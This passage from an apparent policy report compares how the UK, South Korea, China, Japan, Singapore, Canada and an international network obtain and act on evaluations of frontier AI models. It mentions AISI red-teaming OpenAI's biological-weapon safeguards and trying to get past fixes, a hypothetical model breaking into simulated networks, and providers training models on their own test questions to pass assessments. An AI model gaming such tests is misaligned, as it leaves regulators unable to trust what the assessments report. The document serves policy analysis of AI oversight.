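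Those agreements depend on goodwill, and in September 2026 the companies' goodwill was not enough to maintain AISI's access to new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites press reports that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

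Seventeen days is about a fifth of the time between releases for a developer that releases a model every three months. If the developer had planned two weeks of outside testing before a launch, AISI would have missed all of it. A British law on access might not have helped much, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and most have their headquarters, staff and computers in the United States.

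### How outside evaluators work with AISI

AISI deals with outside evaluators mainly by hiring them, funding them and giving them tools. The 2025 notice sought a partner to research and test what models can do in cyber operations and when acting on their own. AISI also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. If a report includes its Inspect logs, AISI's staff can read them without converting them from another format, which would save time when they check the method or repeat a test.

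The funding raises a small question of independence, because AISI tests OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government press release, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended. The project had more than £27 million in total. The pledge is unlikely to sway a test result, since it supports research and equals about 8% of AISI's annual budget. However, AISI would expect a private evaluator to disclose a similar payment.

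None of this gives evaluators a regular way to submit a report that a developer commissioned. AISI can read such a report if the evaluator's contract allows sharing it, but there is no known published procedure covering whom to contact, how AISI would protect the text, or when it would reply. Writing such a procedure would cost little and require no new law.

AISI is well placed to pass on a warning because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, as Transformer notes, and its findings inform regulators' work. In the invented case of the model that broke into 17% of simulated networks, AISI could repeat the test with the developer's consent and have the cyber centre warn British companies, but it could not make the developer add a safeguard.

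Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a domestic industry of testing firms. AISI would set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national accreditation body, would certify the firms that met them. This would give Britain approved testers sooner than a new regulator could, and AISI's own testing experience would make the requirements more realistic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the plan would require a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and that AISI would have to avoid overstretching its technical staff.

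### What goodwill has achieved

OpenAI has given one of the fullest public accounts of a developer changing its safeguards because of AISI's findings. In May 2025, AISI began attacking the defences meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for help with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests, its internal safety guidance, and the written reasoning of the monitor that looks for misuse, none of which ordinary customers get.

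AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that some had led to engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies and further training for its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. AISI and OpenAI met often, so AISI could report a weakness and then try to get past the fix.

A legal power to demand access would not easily have produced this. Officials would have to know what to ask for, and a reluctant company could answer only the exact question. In this case, OpenAI's engineers wanted the attacks to succeed in the laboratory so that they could stop them elsewhere.

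But the account comes from OpenAI, which chose what to describe. The weaknesses were also easy to agree about, because OpenAI had no reason to want people to get past its safeguards, and improving its classifiers was much less of a burden than delaying the launch would have been. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because AISI objected to it. Relying on goodwill seems to work well for flaws that the company wants to fix anyway, but there is little evidence about what happens when AISI and the company disagree.

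Skilled testers may also get access that a regulator does not. AISI found weaknesses in Anthropic's Mythos model, while the European Commission waited months for access to it. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so both bodies relied on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, and AISI had more testers and an established relationship with the company.

### The state of British law

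The House of Commons committee that asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment published a report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports, demand evidence of safety before release or halt deployment. The UK also lacks independent verification of developers' claims and protection for whistleblowers. The committee argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks are acceptable and that AISI cannot make that decision for it.

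The committee can recommend laws but not make them. The nearest thing to legislation is a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a House of Lords version dated 17 June 2026. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and an industry consultation would fill in the details. The bill is not known to have become law by early December.

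The amendment's reach is disputed. The Cabinet Office described a plan to consider how organisations might identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. On this reading, the government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and punish a refusal.

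Even on Smith's reading, the power would depend on a link to an essential service, so a developer could still withhold a damaging evaluation of an internal model. On the government's reading, an incident would trigger reporting, so a test that found a danger before anyone was harmed might not count. The secondary legislation could define "near miss" to include such a test.

Smith mainly objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. If tougher AI law explained the whole difference, copying the EU would lead developers to delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. The true effect is probably smaller, because the EU also has other rules that can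 delay a launch.

Howse (2026) wrote in September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were also considering whether the government should be able to limit access to an AI system that seriously threatens national security. No such power is known to have been enacted.

Britain could start with a much smaller step by requiring developers to give AISI any independent evaluation they already hold of a model on sale in the country. This would require no new tests and no judgement about acceptable risk. However, AISI would have seen METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic only if the requirement also covered evaluations of a company's internal work, which developers would resist most.

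### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to have a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents. Developers must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. A decree sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the Illinois and California laws, and adds further conditions, so the duty applies to very few models. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, whose tasks include submitting these results.

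The Act does not require an outside evaluator to take part. If a developer hires one, the ministry receives the findings when the developer includes them in its submission. An evaluator may also be able to report to the ministry directly, because the ministry can investigate after receiving a report or complaint that a company has broken its safety duties. The evaluator would have to describe a breach of the law, as with the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Evidence that the developer never assessed the risk of its model breaking into networks might be enough, but evidence that the model can do this would not be enough by itself.

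Officials can then demand documents, visit the company and order it to stop or correct the violation, but the largest administrative fine for ignoring such an order is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A basic outside audit costs at least 15 times as much, based on prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year in which it would generally not impose fines. A large developer will probably obey an order anyway to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry, but the fine gives it almost no additional reason to do so.

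Product certification is voluntary in South Korea. Under the AI Basic Act, the government can support private verification and certification, and public bodies should favour certified products when they use "high-impact" AI, such as systems in healthcare or hiring. The Telecommunications Technology Association, which also writes technical standards, already certifies the trustworthiness of AI products.

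South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded electronics research institute, and planned to grow to about 30 staff in 2025. It does research and testing, while the ministry holds the legal powers. A report could therefore reach officials who can issue orders but need the institute to explain it. This arrangement works only if the two share documents quickly. The institute's current budget is unknown.

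### China

China controls the release of AI services more directly than any other country discussed here. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

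China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment in a February 2024 technical document, which a national standard has since replaced. The 2024 document required a provider to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors drew at least 1,000 of them and checked the model's answers, at least 90% of which had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, so a provider could not pass by making the model refuse everything.

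This rule is unusually exact, but a model that should fail can still pass by chance. A model that gives acceptable answers to 89% of all such questions, just below the limit, would pass a 1,000-question test roughly one time in six, because the standard error is about one percentage point. The provider also writes the question bank, so it can train the model on those questions and score well without making the model safer.

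The provider can do the assessment itself, in which case several named executives must sign the report, or hire an outside body. An outside body's findings therefore reach the state as part of the provider's filing, as they do in the EU. The regulator can also check the findings itself. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions.

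Several testing bodies in China are independent of AI developers but close to the government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its own AI safety benchmarks. It also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research institutions that began representing China in international AI safety discussions in 2025. China has no known public scheme for licensing private evaluators of frontier models.

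The regulator can demand explanations of a model's training data and algorithms, refuse a filing, order corrections or suspend a service. But the 31 risks fall into five groups: content that offends "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. None of these groups covers a model's ability to attack computer networks, so the 17% result in the invented case would have no obvious place on the form.

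The measures also do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a developer can use a dangerous model internally without filing. Other Chinese policy papers do discuss loss of control and misuse, and officials may ask companies about both in private. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process, but not their assessments. Its budget and staff for this work are unknown.

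### Japan, Singapore and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. It sets no penalties and creates no duty to file an evaluation. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. Companies are supposed to cooperate. Officials used this approach in January 2026 when they questioned X about sexualised images people had made with its chatbot, Grok.

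Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. That September it published one guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If someone volunteers an evaluator's report, the institute could use it to improve its guides or alert a ministry, but it could not compel an answer. Its current staff and budget are unknown.

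Japan also started the G7's Hiroshima process, which led to a public reporting system at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Since 2025, developers have been able to publish answers there to a common set of questions, including some about independent testing. The OECD does not check the answers, and a developer can describe an outside test without attaching the report.

Singapore has done more than most countries to connect private testers with the state without a law. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecommunications, set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops testing tools. One tool, Project Moonshot, lets a company run benchmarks and attacks on a product built on a language model.

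In February 2025 the Authority and the Foundation began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The pairs tested working products, such as tools for hospitals and banks, instead of the underlying models. The organisers published the lessons that May. Testers had to work out which failures mattered in each setting, and suitable test data rarely existed in advance. They often needed to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They found AI graders useful only when used with care, which fits the high rates of disagreement in the later joint tests between national institutes.

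The pilot shows how a standards body can use outside findings. The testers' experience informed a "starter kit" of recommended tests, and a permanent programme for pairing companies with testers followed in July 2025. But the companies joined voluntarily, mostly to improve their products. A frontier developer would have no duty to report an embarrassing result to the Authority, which has no specific power to act on what it learns about a frontier model.

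Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a separate body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government committed S$50 million to the centre in 2022, before it became the safety institute. The share that now pays for model testing is unknown.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have placed duties on companies with high-impact systems and let a minister order audits, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. No comparable federal law is known to have replaced it. Canada still has a voluntary 2023 code for advanced generative AI.

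The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of its research goes through CIFAR, a research charity that funds outside academics, and part through the National Research Council, a government laboratory. The government can receive academic findings through CIFAR's grants, but it receives a developer's private evaluation only if someone chooses to share it. Even then, the institute can only offer advice.

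### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American centre had already dropped "safety" from its name, and the British institute had replaced it with "security". The new name also describes the network's work more accurately. Members share test methods, code and translated tasks, run joint exercises and write guides for evaluators, but they don't maintain a shared repository of evaluators' reports.

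No treaty requires a member to pass a report on, and several things can prevent one from doing so even if it wants to:

- The evaluator's contract may name one government as the permitted reader. Giving the report to another would be a breach.
- Domestic law may restrict sharing. The EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have an agreement to protect it. Most members of the network are not regulators.
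- The result may be classified, like those of the American cyber tests.
- A government may want to keep an advantage, or finish its own review first, as the White House did in September.

Britain's cyber bill would create a new restriction of this kind. Telecompaper reports that the government promised to limit international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to the network but not to these groups, so they could not receive incident reports collected under the bill. The restriction should not affect what AISI learns through its voluntary agreements, which have their own terms.

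Two members can agree to share more. The American and British institutes have a memorandum of understanding on research and testing, which helped them jointly assess Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Sharing was easy in this case because anyone could soon download the model and neither institute had to reveal a partner company's secrets.

The lack of sharing wastes scarce experts' time. If seven bodies each fully checked the same 24 reports a year, they would need 84 specialists between them. If they trusted one another's work, 12 would be enough. Some repetition is valuable. The network found the scoring error in its 2024 exercise only because three laboratories had measured the same thing. But a second check of only the most worrying reports would provide most of that benefit.

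A short alert could cross borders more easily than a full report. It could give the model and version, the kind of danger, the success rate and whether the developer knew. In the invented case, an alert that a model had broken into 17% of simulated networks when given two hours per attempt would give an official in Tokyo reason to start asking questions without helping anyone attack a network. The evaluator and the developer would have to allow such alerts in their contract before testing began, because a developer is unlikely to agree to them after a bad result.

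### The national bodies side by side

The sums in this table are hard to compare because some cover a whole institute, others cover a single programme, and several date from the year a government announced the money. For the United States, the table covers only federal bodies.

| Jurisdiction and main body | Power to demand reports | Power to act on them | Approval of testers | Budget | Staff | Publication |
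|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | None (2026) | None of its own; the Commerce Department has used export controls (2026) | No federal scheme for frontier AI (2026) | $10m appropriation and $5m from a loan (2026) | Unknown; less than a third of UK AISI's (2026) | Chinese models and test methods; no pre-release tests of American models since 2025 |
| European Union: AI Office | Yes, from developers (since August 2026) | The Commission can order changes, restrict or recall models, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (since August 2026) | No general scheme for model evaluators; the Commission appoints its own experts (2026) | Total unknown; about €9m over three years for technical assistance (2025) | More than 40 in the safety unit (2026) | Joint tests; no evaluations of its own known (2026) |
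| United Kingdom: UK AISI | None (2026) | None (2026) | None for AI; certification of individuals planned (2025) | £66m a year (2026) | More than 100 technical; total unknown (2026) | Trends report, research and some model assessments (2026) |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT, with its AI Safety Institute | Yes, for the largest systems (since January 2026) | Orders to stop or correct violations; fines up to 30m won, with a grace period (2026) | Voluntary product certification (2026) | Unknown | About 30 planned for the institute (2025); current number unknown | Developers' filings not known to be public (2026) |
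| China: Cyberspace Administration | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion (since 2023) | Can refuse a filing, order corrections or suspend a service (since 2023) | No known licence for frontier evaluators | Unknown | Unknown | Lists of filed services, without the assessments (2025) |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | None; companies are expected to cooperate with the government (since 2025) | Government guidance and advice, no penalties (since 2025) | None known | Unknown | Unknown | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming (2024) |
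| Singapore: Infocomm Media Development Authority, with the Digital Trust Centre | None specific to frontier AI (2025) | None specific to frontier AI (2025) | Pairs companies with testers; no licence known (2025) | S$50m for the Digital Trust Centre (2022); current testing budget unknown | Unknown | Testing tools and lessons from the pilot (2025) |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | None known (2025) | None known (2025) | None known | C$50m over five years (2024) | Unknown | Research and joint tests (2025) |
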